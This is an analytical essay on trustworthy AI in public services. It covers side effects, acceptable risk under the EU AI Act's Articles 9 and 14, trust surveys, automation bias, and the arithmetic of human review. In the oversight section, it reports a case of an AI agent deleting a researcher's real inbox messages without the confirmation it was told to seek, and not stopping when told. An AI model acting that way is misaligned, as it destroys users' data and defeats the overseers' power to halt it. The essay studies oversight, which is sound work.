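Kelp and Simion usefully point out in their reply that a gang member is trustworthy for his boss and not for his victims. Likewise, the city may be justified in relying on the delaying software even if the applicants are not. This works only if the definition specifies for whom the system is trustworthy, which the reduction claim leaves out. In some traditions, even this relative kind of trustworthiness would not count. Song and colleagues explain that *xìn*, the Confucian virtue of trustworthiness,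 includes judging whether a promise should still be kept. Someone who promises to help a friend and then learns that the friend has committed murder would be right to refuse. Software that carries out any task it receives lacks *xìn* because it doesn't make this judgment.

#### A medicine with known side effects

Imagine a medicine that cures an infection in 95 of 100 patients and gives 20 of them nausea for a day, with a warning about the nausea in its leaflet. The nausea is an unwanted side effect, because patients dislike it and it was not part of the goal. Yet the medicine works as described in the leaflet, and most doctors would call it trustworthy. This example counts against the other half of the original claim, that avoiding unwanted side effects is necessary.

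The version that treats trustworthiness as a matter of degree can partly account for this, since the nausea would lower the medicine's trustworthiness a little. But it cannot explain why the leaflet matters. If a second manufacturer sold the same medicine without a warning, and its patients happened to suffer the same side effects, the first medicine would still deserve more trust. Jacovi and colleagues' account explains the difference, because only the first manufacturer's contract mentions the nausea.

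A defender could instead say that patients who know about the nausea and take the medicine anyway no longer object to the nausea, so it isn't unwanted. Then whether the effect counts as unwanted depends on the patient's consent, which engineers can't find by examining the medicine.

Disclosure also helps people less when they have no choice. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) applies the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger to AI. A risk is possible damage from one's own decision, while a danger is possible damage from outside. A government that runs a nuclear power plant takes a risk, and people across the border face a danger. The patient takes a risk when she swallows the pill. A tenant who reads on the city's website that checks may take five weeks faces a danger, because she cannot apply anywhere else.

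#### Harmless by luck

Suppose the city's software marks an application as fraudulent whenever the applicant's surname is too long for the database. In its first month it processes 1,000 applications and causes no harm, because none of the applicants has such a long surname. Even so, nobody who knew about the fault would rely on the software.

Simion and Kelp's theory gives the right answer here, because a disposition to fulfil one's obligations is more than a record of having fulfilled them. The defender of premise 2 can borrow this idea and judge the machine by what it would do across the conditions it is likely to meet. The case of luck does not refute this revised claim.

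It does make trustworthiness harder to measure. Let p be the chance that a typical application leads to harm. The chance of 1,000 harmless applications in a row is

(1 − p)^1000

if the applications are independent of each other. This is still 5% when p is 0.003. A month without harm is therefore weak evidence against a rate of 3 in 1,000, which would mean about 30 harmed applicants among the next 10,000. Even this calculation assumes that later applicants resemble earlier ones, which is exactly what fails when someone with a long surname moves to the city.

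The software may change as well. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, notes that AI systems need retraining, which alters how they work. He characterises their trustworthiness by the capabilities they must uphold over time. A clean record from before the last retraining may belong to what was, in the relevant sense, a different system.

#### A decision that nobody authorised

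In the last case, a city council committee is supposed to decide the order in which families on a waiting list get public housing, but a junior official secretly lets a program do it. By chance or good design, the program produces exactly the order the committee would have chosen, so each family gets the same flat on the same day as it would have if the committee had decided.

The program has done its task and changed nothing compared with what the committee would have done, so every measure of side effects that compares two states of the world would return zero. The families still have grounds for complaint, because the power to order the list belonged to the committee and an official gave it away without the right to do so. This is wrong even without damage, just as it is wrong for a stranger to walk through your garden while you are out, even if they leave no trace.

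Blaming the official and not the program is reasonable if the question is about the program, but it does not help the city decide whether the families should trust the arrangement as a whole. Tests of the program would not show that the committee had been bypassed. Open Knowledge worries that a label such as "trustworthy AI" could cut off debate about whether to deploy a tool at all.

### Justified distrust of a reliable system

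Paaßen and colleagues argue that people can have good reason to distrust a system that satisfies every technical requirement. Suppose a health insurer uses AI to estimate each customer's risk of future illness, and raises premiums or refuses coverage accordingly. Independent agencies have certified the system. Paaßen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a customer may still be justified in distrusting it. The company has a financial incentive to overestimate risks, even if it never does. The customer cannot see how the scoring works. Perhaps a machine should not make such important decisions at all.

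They call this attitude healthy distrust and do not regard it as the opposite of trust. A customer might trust the system to predict diabetes but distrust how the company uses the prediction. In the psychological research they review, distrustful people did better in unusual situations, where routine strategies fail, but a distrustful mindset also led people to reject correct information.

The insurer's case does not immediately refute premise 2, because justified distrust does not prove that a system is untrustworthy. Kelp and Simion imagine an impeccably trustworthy person whom a joker has surrounded with misleading evidence. Other people would be justified in distrusting this person, but they would be wrong. The insurer's customers may be in the same position, distrusting a system that deserves their trust.

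The comparison is imperfect, though, because the company's incentive to overcharge is a real feature of its situation and not a trick. If the company has been fair only because overcharging hasn't yet been worth the trouble, customers are relying on luck, or on something like the sexist employer's fear of sanctions. If a strict regulator would catch any overcharging, the incentive matters much less. The customer can't learn which is true from a certificate for the software. She needs to know about the company and the regulator, so the third option seems to describe her problem best.

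The customer's last reason, that a machine shouldn't make the decision at all, differs from the others because better evidence about the company would not answer it. The slight preference for public servants in the British survey may rest on a similar principle, or merely on habit.

### The defender's reply

Defenders of the reduction claim can reply to all such cases that every wrong is itself an unwanted effect on someone. Migrants lose money they are entitled to, the families lose the committee's judgement, and the insurer's customers lose the chance to understand or contest a decision. If we count these losses, the systems do have unwanted effects, and the claim correctly implies that they are untrustworthy.

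The reply depends on reading "unwanted side effect" widely. On the narrow reading, the term covers only changes outside the stated goal that damage something an engineer can observe, such as health, property or the date of a payment. On the wide reading, it covers anything about the system or its use to which someone could justifiably object. The two readings treat the cases differently:

| Case | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
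|---|---|---|
| Software that delays migrants' claims on purpose | Passes, because the delays are the goal | Fails, because the delays wrong the applicants |
| Medicine with a warning | Loses some trustworthiness because of the nausea | Passes, if patients freely accept the nausea |
| Software with an undiscovered fault | Passes on its record | Fails, because it exposes people to a danger |
| Program that secretly orders the waiting list | Passes | Fails, because nobody had the right to hand over the decision |

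The wide reading gets all four cases right because it includes the word "justifiably". Without that word, the applicant who forged his payslips could make any fraud detector untrustworthy by objecting to it. But deciding whether an objection is justified requires first knowing what people are entitled to, what they have consented to, and who may decide for them. The wide reading therefore makes the human factor part of the definition of an unwanted effect.

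The reduction claim is therefore testable but false on a narrow reading. Its defender can avoid the counterexamples by reading it more widely, but it may then mean only that a trustworthy system does its task and does nothing objectionable. Hardly anyone would deny that, whatever they think about goodwill, consent or authority.

The wide reading also stretches the word "effect". In the waiting-list case, it is hard to find a change that the program caused. The families object to how the decision was made, which is part of the program's use rather than a consequence of it. One can call this an effect, but engineers' methods for detecting side effects would not apply to it.

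Zanotti and colleagues consider a similar move, stretching the word "reliance" to include ethical requirements. They fear that people would then treat ethical problems as design problems with technical solutions, and that responsibility would shift away from humans. This worry seems sound for the reduction claim too. Their other argument, that the notion of reliance hardly captures risk and vulnerability, is weaker. Someone who relies on a seat belt, one of their own examples, is surely vulnerable if it breaks.

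### What the wide reading is still good for

Even if the wide reading is nearly empty as a definition, it is useful as an instruction. An organisation that follows it asks who could justifiably object to a system, and on what grounds, before deciding what to measure, and many of the answers lead to tests.

Jacovi and colleagues show how this could work by treating broad trust in an AI system as trust in many contracts, each with its own methods of evaluation. They derive the contracts from the European guidelines and list, for each requirement, the documents and analyses that could help check it. For example, standardised descriptions of a model's performance can support a contract about accuracy, and descriptions of its training data can support one about privacy.

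The city could do the same with the objections it expects. An applicant might object to waiting, so the city could promise that no flag will delay a payment by more than two weeks, and publish the longest delay each month. She might object to getting no explanation, so it could promise a written reason within three days. Even for the objection about authority, a clerk can check whether the council voted on the software before the city started using it.

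However, Jacovi and colleagues list no document or analysis for fallback plans or accessibility. They list a fairness checklist for redress and regular stakeholder feedback, but no method of analysis. Some of these gaps may have closed since 2020. Others are probably permanent, because a checklist can record that the city asked applicants for their views, but not whether it gave those views enough weight.

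Measurement also cannot show that the list of contracts is complete. If nobody at the city thinks of people who are too afraid to apply, no contract will mention them, and the software could fulfil every contract while they go without help. To widen the list, the city has to talk to people outside the engineering department and work out by argument which of their objections are justified.

The two readings are most misleading when combined. Suppose a councillor asks whether the screening software is trustworthy, and the city replies that it is, because it does nothing that anyone could reasonably object to. When asked for evidence, the city provides the software's error rate and certified radius. The city's assurance uses the wide reading, but its evidence supports only the narrow one. A councillor who doesn't notice the switch will think the engineers have tested the city's right to use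 the software.

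## Social acceptance and acceptable risk

Even if the city learns what people object to, it can't assume that they are right. Social acceptance and acceptability can differ, because people sometimes put up with things they shouldn't have to and sometimes reject things that would do them good.

### Acceptance without acceptability, and the reverse

In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, Taebi (2016) argues that policymakers who evaluate risky technologies tend to focus on acceptance, which can hide ethical problems, especially when a risk crosses borders or generations. His main case is a repository for nuclear waste from several countries. Suppose a region agrees to store foreign waste in return for a yearly payment, and every adult votes in favour. A survey would find complete acceptance, but the waste will remain dangerous for thousands of years, and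 the plan might still be unfair to future residents, who have no vote.

AI can also gain acceptance it doesn't deserve. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) cites evidence that discrimination by an algorithm causes less outrage than discrimination by a person. A program that turned away housing applicants because of their ethnicity would probably attract fewer protests than a clerk who did the same, even though the applicants would lose the same homes.

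Conversely, people may come to distrust a largely reliable application after seeing it make mistakes. Suppose a city's software reminds tenants about missing documents, and the reminders halve the number of claims that fail for lack of paperwork. Then one reminder goes to a man who has just died, a newspaper prints his widow's story, and most residents want the software gone. Their reaction is understandable, but the software may still be worth keeping.

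The residents' anger is also useful evidence. Roeser's *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* argues that emotions about risk can draw attention to morally important features that people would otherwise miss. The anger might lead someone to notice that the software never checks the register of deaths, a fault that doesn't show up in the count of failed claims.

Taebi therefore considers the two kinds of analysis complementary and proposes combining them through wide reflective equilibrium, a method he takes from John Rawls. People compare their judgements about particular cases with moral principles and background theories, and revise whatever fits worst until they all cohere. Surveys can supply the judgements, and ethical analysis the principles. If most residents thought a five-week delay was fine for migrants but not for citizens, the principle of equal treatment would be a reason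 to revise that judgement. A principle might also have to change if nearly everyone strongly objected to something it allowed. However, two groups could follow this method carefully and still reach different conclusions.

### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

The EU AI Act relies heavily on acceptability. In the 2021 proposal, which Laux and colleagues analysed, the European Commission wanted to ban AI practices with unacceptable risks and to allow high-risk systems on the market if their remaining risks were acceptable. Passing an assessment before release was supposed to ensure that high-risk systems were trustworthy. This approach resembles the reduction claim, with a threshold for acceptable risk added.

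Laux and colleagues object that this conflates acceptable risk with trustworthiness. Whether a risk is acceptable is a judgement someone makes about a system. Trustworthiness is the standard for deciding whether people's trust is well placed, and in the public sector it also depends on the institution that uses the system. Even if engineers judge the screening software's risks acceptable, tenants still need to know whether those engineers and the city deserve their trust.

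The proposal left most of these judgements to developers, on the grounds that they know more about their systems than a public authority does. For many high-risk systems, developers could rely on internal checks instead of an outside auditor. The proposal defined roles for providers, distributors and several public authorities, but none for the people a system makes decisions about. The final Act includes a section on remedies, but a remedy usually comes after someone else has judged the risk.

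Laux and colleagues also criticise the sharp line between trustworthy and untrustworthy systems. In their view, developers and institutions have to maintain trustworthiness through repeated controls, communication and accountability. The screening software could pass every test in January but deserve less trust by June because the city had dismissed half its appeals staff. They therefore consider it futile to label a complex AI system trustworthy before it goes on the market.

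### The wording of Article 9

The final Act differs from the proposal, so the criticism needs checking against the current text. Article 9, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires risk management measures for high-risk systems to ensure that the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The sentence doesn't specify who judges, but in practice the provider will judge first, since it has to run the risk management system.

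The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". The proposal had required reduction as far as possible, and legal scholars disagree about whether the new wording allows providers to weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents. Suppose that ten of the honest tenants flagged by the city's software lose their homes each year. A better income check would save four of these homes and cost €60,000. If v is the cost assigned to one eviction, a cost–benefit test requires the better check only if

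4v > 60,000

that is, if v is greater than €15,000. A supplier that counted only court fees and the landlord's losses might put v at €10,000 and leave the check out. If it also counted what the family loses, it might arrive at €20,000 and include it. Like the weight on the dirty rug, v is a judgement about whose losses matter and how much. The EU expert group's guidelines rule out such balancing for absolute rights such as human dignity.

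Article 9 weakens the criticism that the Act treats trustworthiness as fixed. It describes risk management as "a continuous iterative process" over the system's whole lifecycle, with regular reviews that include data collected after release. If the software started flagging delivery riders at a high rate, the provider would have to reconsider the risk. But the provider still controls this process and could update the risk file every month without tenants hearing about it.

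Article 9 also applies only to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's development or design, or by supplying technical information. The supplier can improve the income check, but it can do little about a council that never voted on the software or a city that stops paying rent during investigations.

The Act also takes the system's "intended purpose" as the starting point for its risk assessment, whereas members of the public may first judge the purpose itself. When several British public institutions studied attitudes to data science in government, participants first considered the aim of the policy and whether data science was better than existing methods. They weighed the benefits against privacy and unintended consequences only if they accepted the aim and the method. A tenant who rejects the purpose of the screening software may therefore not care whether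 its remaining risk is 1% or 2%.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, AI literacy rules and the original prohibitions |
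| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

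Article 9 has been postponed because the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The city's software would probably fall under Annex III, which includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. As of December 2026, Article 9 therefore does not yet oblige the software's supplier to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

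One reason for the delay is a lack of technical standards. Under the law, a high-risk system that conforms to the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. The people who write these standards will presumably make some of the judgements that Article 9 requires.

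Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment is more cosmetic than real and only bought time. Unlike Laux and colleagues, she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Postponement resolves neither complaint, since it leaves Article 9's standard of acceptability as vague as before.

Companies that provide general-purpose models already make similar judgements internally. The EU code of practice calls for them to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how to do this under the supervision of each company's management body. This makes it clearer whom to blame inside the company when something goes wrong, but it doesn't give outsiders a say in those judgements.

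Legislators, however, decided which risks were unacceptable when they wrote the prohibitions, and a provider cannot make a prohibited system lawful by judging its risks acceptable. The newest prohibition, on AI that creates intimate images of people without their consent, came into force on 2 December, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026).

### What a focus on harmful effects leaves out

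Bareis argues in *The trustification of AI* that the debate on trustworthy AI is fixated on a technical understanding of AI and on "debugging" its harmful effects, for example by removing bias or making models easier to interpret. He sees merit in this work but thinks it neglects the social conditions that connect trust with AI. He also finds no definition of trust in the EU's rules, which makes their use of "trustworthy" slightly circular, since AI in Europe is in effect trustworthy because the EU regulates it.

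Bareis lists four things that an assessment should consider:

- how users experience AI, which they may treat almost as another person
- the network of people and companies behind it, from programmers to the platforms that control access
- how regulators deal with uncertainty and choose between conflicting values
- the stories that companies, politicians and the media tell about AI

An engineer could find the city's software harmless and still miss most of what shapes tenants' opinion of it. Tenants never see the code and know the software from a letter with the city's crest, a neighbour's account of being investigated, and perhaps a politician's promise to catch cheats. If the letter reads like an accusation, tenants may stop trusting the city even though the software only flagged their case for a second look.

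Much of this explains why people trust or distrust AI rather than whether they should. But the companies behind the software and the regulator's choices affect whether it deserves trust, as the insurer's case showed. Bareis also points out that citizens who voice distrust can act as watchdogs by drawing attention to badly designed systems or to regulators who have grown too close to industry. A government that treats distrust merely as an obstacle to adoption may miss these warnings.

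### Enforcement and expertise

Defenders of the Act can reply that a regulator can enforce a limit on risk but cannot make tenants trust the software. An inspector can check whether it flags more than 5% of honest applications and fine the supplier if it does. Laux and colleagues agree that institutions can enforce trustworthiness, for example through audits with sanctions, but cannot command trust. A law that required a certain level of public trust might also reward whoever ran the best publicity campaign.

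This is a good reason to regulate systems rather than attitudes, but it doesn't show where the 5% should come from. Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but gives no figures. Enforcing a threshold is fairly straightforward once someone has set it, so the dispute is mainly about who should set it.

One view, which Laux and colleagues associate with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that experts should decide how to regulate new technology because laypeople and politicians regularly misjudge the costs and benefits. Public opinion can also conflict with people's rights. In a study by Kennedy and colleagues of algorithms that predict reoffending, respondents were more troubled by missed reoffenders than by people wrongly predicted to reoffend. Many criminal law systems have the opposite priority and accept that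 some guilty people will go free to avoid punishing the innocent. A developer who followed majority opinion when setting the threshold for predicting reoffending could wrongly flag more people.

The evidence supports consulting experts on facts, but an engineer who can estimate how many evictions a threshold will cause has no special knowledge of how many evictions are justified to prevent fraud. Political theorists likewise argue that unequal knowledge need not lead to unequal political power.

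Expertise also doesn't remove conflicts of interest. Developers want to sell their systems, and the outside auditors in the 2021 proposal, called notified bodies, would have charged them fees. Developers also seemed free to choose their auditor, so a lenient one could expect repeat business. The proposal required auditors to be independent and impartial, but Laux and colleagues doubt that a legal requirement is enough in practice. The argument from expertise is much stronger for independent experts than for experts the developer pays.

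Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, read the Act more favourably. Nobody has time to investigate every system they depend on, so the Act divides the work among providers, users and authorities. Its requirements are proxies for trustworthiness that let people trust a system without examining it themselves. But Ho and Caals don't think the standard proxies are adequate everywhere, and they argue that trust should be participatory for systems that developers are still testing in the real world.

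Laux and colleagues also think that laypeople need reliable intermediaries. They add that someone has to use the accountability mechanisms, because the mere possibility of holding a developer to account does not justify trust. For example, an appeals office that no tenant has heard of is poor evidence that an AI system is trustworthy.

### Whether people need to trust what they use

The Commission had an economic reason to care about trust. Its 2020 white paper called a lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". One objection is that people often use systems they don't trust because they have no alternative. Attitudes to AI policy may not depend on trust either. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, Americans' trust in various organisations to develop and manage AI responsibly did not predict whether they supported developing it.

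The objection is less convincing where people have a choice. In an experiment by Yalcin and colleagues, participants in the United States accepted that an algorithmic judge might be quicker and cheaper, but they trusted it less than a human judge and were less willing to bring a case before it. A city can measure such reluctance only in services people are free to avoid.

Even if the objection were completely right, it would only be an argument against using trust to sell AI. AI systems would still need to be trustworthy, especially for people who can't opt out of them.

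### Trust and accepted risk: which causes which?

Policymakers who want to increase acceptance need to know what causes it. Risk researchers have found a strong correlation between people's trust in the institutions that manage a risk and their acceptance of that risk. Laux and colleagues describe two explanations:

- Trust comes first. People trust the regulator, so they perceive the risk as small and accept the technology.
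- Acceptance comes first. People already like the technology, so they judge both the risk and the regulator favourably.

They cite Eiser and colleagues, who studied food technologies, and Poortinga and Pidgeon for both possibilities, and conclude that it is unclear whether trust leads to acceptance or acceptance leads to trust. A single survey can't settle this, because under either explanation people who trust the regulator will also accept the risk. The city could learn more by changing one thing at a time. If it put a respected ombudsman in charge of complaints without changing the software, and acceptance rose, trust would probably be part of the cause. If a faster version of the software also improved people's opinion of the ombudsman, that would favour the second explanation. Both effects could well occur together.

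Whether trust or acceptance comes first matters for the AI Act. If trust comes first, people will have to trust the Act and its enforcers before its approval can reassure them about a system. If acceptance comes first, people's experience of AI and general attitude to it will matter more than any official approval.

Whichever explanation is right, attempts to increase trust have had mixed results. When the United Kingdom required annual reports to Parliament on animal experiments, the transparency seems to have increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies. In China, a survey of people who had just used "Tax Baby", an automated voice service for tax questions, found no significant relationship between using it and trust in government. These results don't make transparency a mistake. Tenants may trust the city less after it publishes its software's error rate because they now know how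 often the software is wrong.

### What trust surveys measure

*AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (Euronews, August 2026) reported that surveys on both sides of the Atlantic had found the public more wary of AI than impressed by it. People also distrusted the technology executives who promote it. This is a problem for companies that want people to welcome their products, but it doesn't establish that the products are untrustworthy.

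People also trust some AI developers more than others. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, Americans had only low to moderate trust in any institution to develop and manage AI in the public's interest. They trusted university researchers most, followed by the US military, and Facebook least. The survey took place shortly after the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, which may have lowered trust in technology companies. A repeat survey could therefore show a large change in trust even if the AI had not improved.

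The wording of the questions is another problem. A survey by Chen and Wen asked people how far they agreed with the statement "I trust the AI science community to do what is right". This leaves out most of what "B is trustworthy for A with regard to x" requires. A respondent who trusts a university laboratory to report its results honestly, but doesn't trust a start-up to do so, can give only one answer. Even a precise question about the software's makers wouldn't show whether she trusts the city to use it fairly.

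Trust also varies with the task. In an experiment in Japan, Aoki found that people trusted government chatbots less for questions about parental support than for questions about sorting waste, so an average across the two would describe neither service well. Most of this research also comes from outside the EU. When Laux and colleagues reviewed studies of public-sector AI in 2022, they found none with participants from today's member states.

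Larger samples don't solve these problems. If half of 1,000 randomly chosen people say they trust AI, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. With 100,000 people it falls to about 0.3 points, but the result is still an estimate of how many people trust AI, not of how reliable the AI is. A city with unreliable software and a popular mayor could easily score higher than one with excellent software and a history of false accusations.

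Surveys are more useful when they ask about people's experience. Suppose a city surveys tenants about its screening software and finds that 70% of those the software has never flagged trust it, compared with 20% of those it wrongly flagged. The gap could reflect resentment, or the flagged tenants could know something about the software that the others don't. The city could ask them how long their payments were stopped and whether anyone explained why, then compare their answers with its own records.

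## Human judgement and oversight

Some wrongly flagged tenants have already paid their rent late by the time they answer a survey. A caseworker who checks a flag quickly enough can prevent the late payment, which is one reason many laws and guidelines call for human oversight of AI systems.

### What a person is supposed to add

The caseworker should be able to do four things that the city's software can't. She can notice what the specification left out, for instance that the cleaner filed her tax return before she lost half her hours. She can weigh the particular case and decide that a missing document matters less when the tenant has just left hospital. She can listen to the tenant, who may know something that isn't in the records. And she can answer for the result, because a tenant or a court can ask her why she stopped the payment.

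Judging each case on its particulars conflicts with treating everyone by the same rules. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes this as an old dilemma for judges, teachers and social workers. Governments buy algorithms to apply rules consistently, then ask people to oversee them because people are flexible. If a caseworker waives the rule about missing documents for one tenant, she has to decide whether to waive it for the next.

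### Approving, monitoring and stopping

Human oversight can mean that a person approves each decision. For example, a caseworker might have to sign off before a city stops a payment. It can also mean monitoring, where the software acts on its own and someone watches its results for problems. Or it can mean only that someone has the power to stop the system, which they may not use for years.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which depends on what overseers know, from intervention, which depends on what they can do. An analyst who sees that flags on delivery riders have tripled can only monitor if she has no authority to suspend the software, while her head of department has that authority but may never see the figures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends choosing the form of oversight according to what is at stake, with closer human involvement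 above a certain value or for vulnerable people.

The power to stop a system helps little if the system ignores the command or acts too fast. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirmation and did not stop when she told it to. Frontier models are also becoming harder to oversee, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026).

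### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Once the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, gives the aim as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

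- understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations" and monitor it for anomalies
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

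Article 14 covers monitoring and the power to stop the system, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. It also doesn't require anyone to hear the person affected. Nor does it limit how many cases one overseer may have to check, so a caseworker with 200 flags a day could have every ability the article lists but no time to use them.

The duty concerning over-reliance is also hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a recruitment system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which may be unfair by the provider's definition. If the overseer accepts the result, the system may have swayed her, or she may have a different view of fairness. Without an agreed standard for the right answer, it is hard to show that she relied on the system too much.

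### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully than they otherwise would. It can cause two kinds of error. In an omission error, a caseworker overlooks a forged payslip because the software didn't flag it. In a commission error, she stops a payment because the software flagged a discrepancy, even though a letter on her desk explains it.

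Limited mental capacity explains over-reliance on AI better than laziness does. According to Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, people can process only so much information, so they use mental shortcuts. These often work well for experienced people in simple, familiar situations, but they can also lead people to follow a wrong suggestion. Experts can be misled too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

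Green reviewed 41 policy documents on the oversight of government algorithms, most of them laws or bills. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven demanded "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded that the vast majority of the evidence contradicted the policies' assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. For example, police in London believed a live facial recognition system's matches three times as often as they were correct. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, so the awareness of this bias that Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for is unlikely to be enough.

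Encouraging people to disagree with the system doesn't solve the problem either. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and they were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion, and upheld a sentence partly because it would have been the same without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

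Other evidence is more favorable to human oversight. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. People also tend to do better if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed, with gains on certain tasks when a system narrows the options and a person chooses among them.

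### People and AI together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined whether people and AI perform better together than either does alone. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone, and both together performed. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

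On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from the same series of experiments illustrate this:

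| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review is weakest where AI outperforms government staff, which is also where governments most want to use it.

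These experiments mostly predate today's models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and obtained 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results and shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Because the analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, most of the experiments presumably used models older than those of late 2026. If AI has improved since then and people haven't, adding a human reviewer may now reduce accuracy more.

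Neither average can predict what would happen in the city's benefits office, because results varied greatly between experiments. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work between them, which may still be useful to the office. But Vaccaro and colleagues consider this finding exploratory and don't claim that dividing the work caused the improvement.

### Ten thousand decisions

Simple arithmetic shows how a conscientious reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 500 wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches 60% of the errors, and overturns only 5% of the correct decisions. The errors that remain are

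errors she misses: 500 × 0.40 = 200

correct decisions she overturns: 9,500 × 0.05 = 475

total: 675

Her review has added 175 errors. Correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms does a lot of damage. If H is the share of errors she catches and F the share of correct decisions she overturns, review reduces the number of errors only if

500H > 9,500F

that is, if H is more than 19 times F.

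| Correct decisions overturned (F) | Errors she must catch for review to help (H) |
|---|---|
| 1% | more than 19% |
| 2% | more than 38% |
| 3% | more than 57% |
| 5% | more than 95% |
| 5.3% or more | impossible |

The reviewer could improve the result without getting any better at spotting errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell right from wrong from how readily they intervene. The first is their sensitivity,

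d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where Φ⁻¹ again turns a share into a number of standard deviations. Her sensitivity is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, she should overturn a decision only when what she sees is at least 19 times as likely for a wrong decision as for a correct one. Under the theory's usual assumptions, she would then catch just 27% of the errors but overturn only 0.6% of the correct decisions, and the total would fall to about 422.

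Some official guidance could instead push her to override the system more often. Green notes that European and British guidance treats decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. Yet a perfect reviewer would agree with this system 95% of the time, and the cautious one would agree 98% of the time. A city that gave its caseworkers a quota of overrides to prove that its oversight was real could easily increase its errors.

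The reviewer would also do better with fewer cases. Suppose the system marks 1,000 of its decisions as doubtful, and these contain 300 of the 500 errors. If she checks only these, and still corrects 60% of the errors and spoils 5% of the correct decisions, she fixes 180 errors and adds 35, which leaves 355 in total. But nobody checks the other 9,000 decisions, which contain 200 errors.

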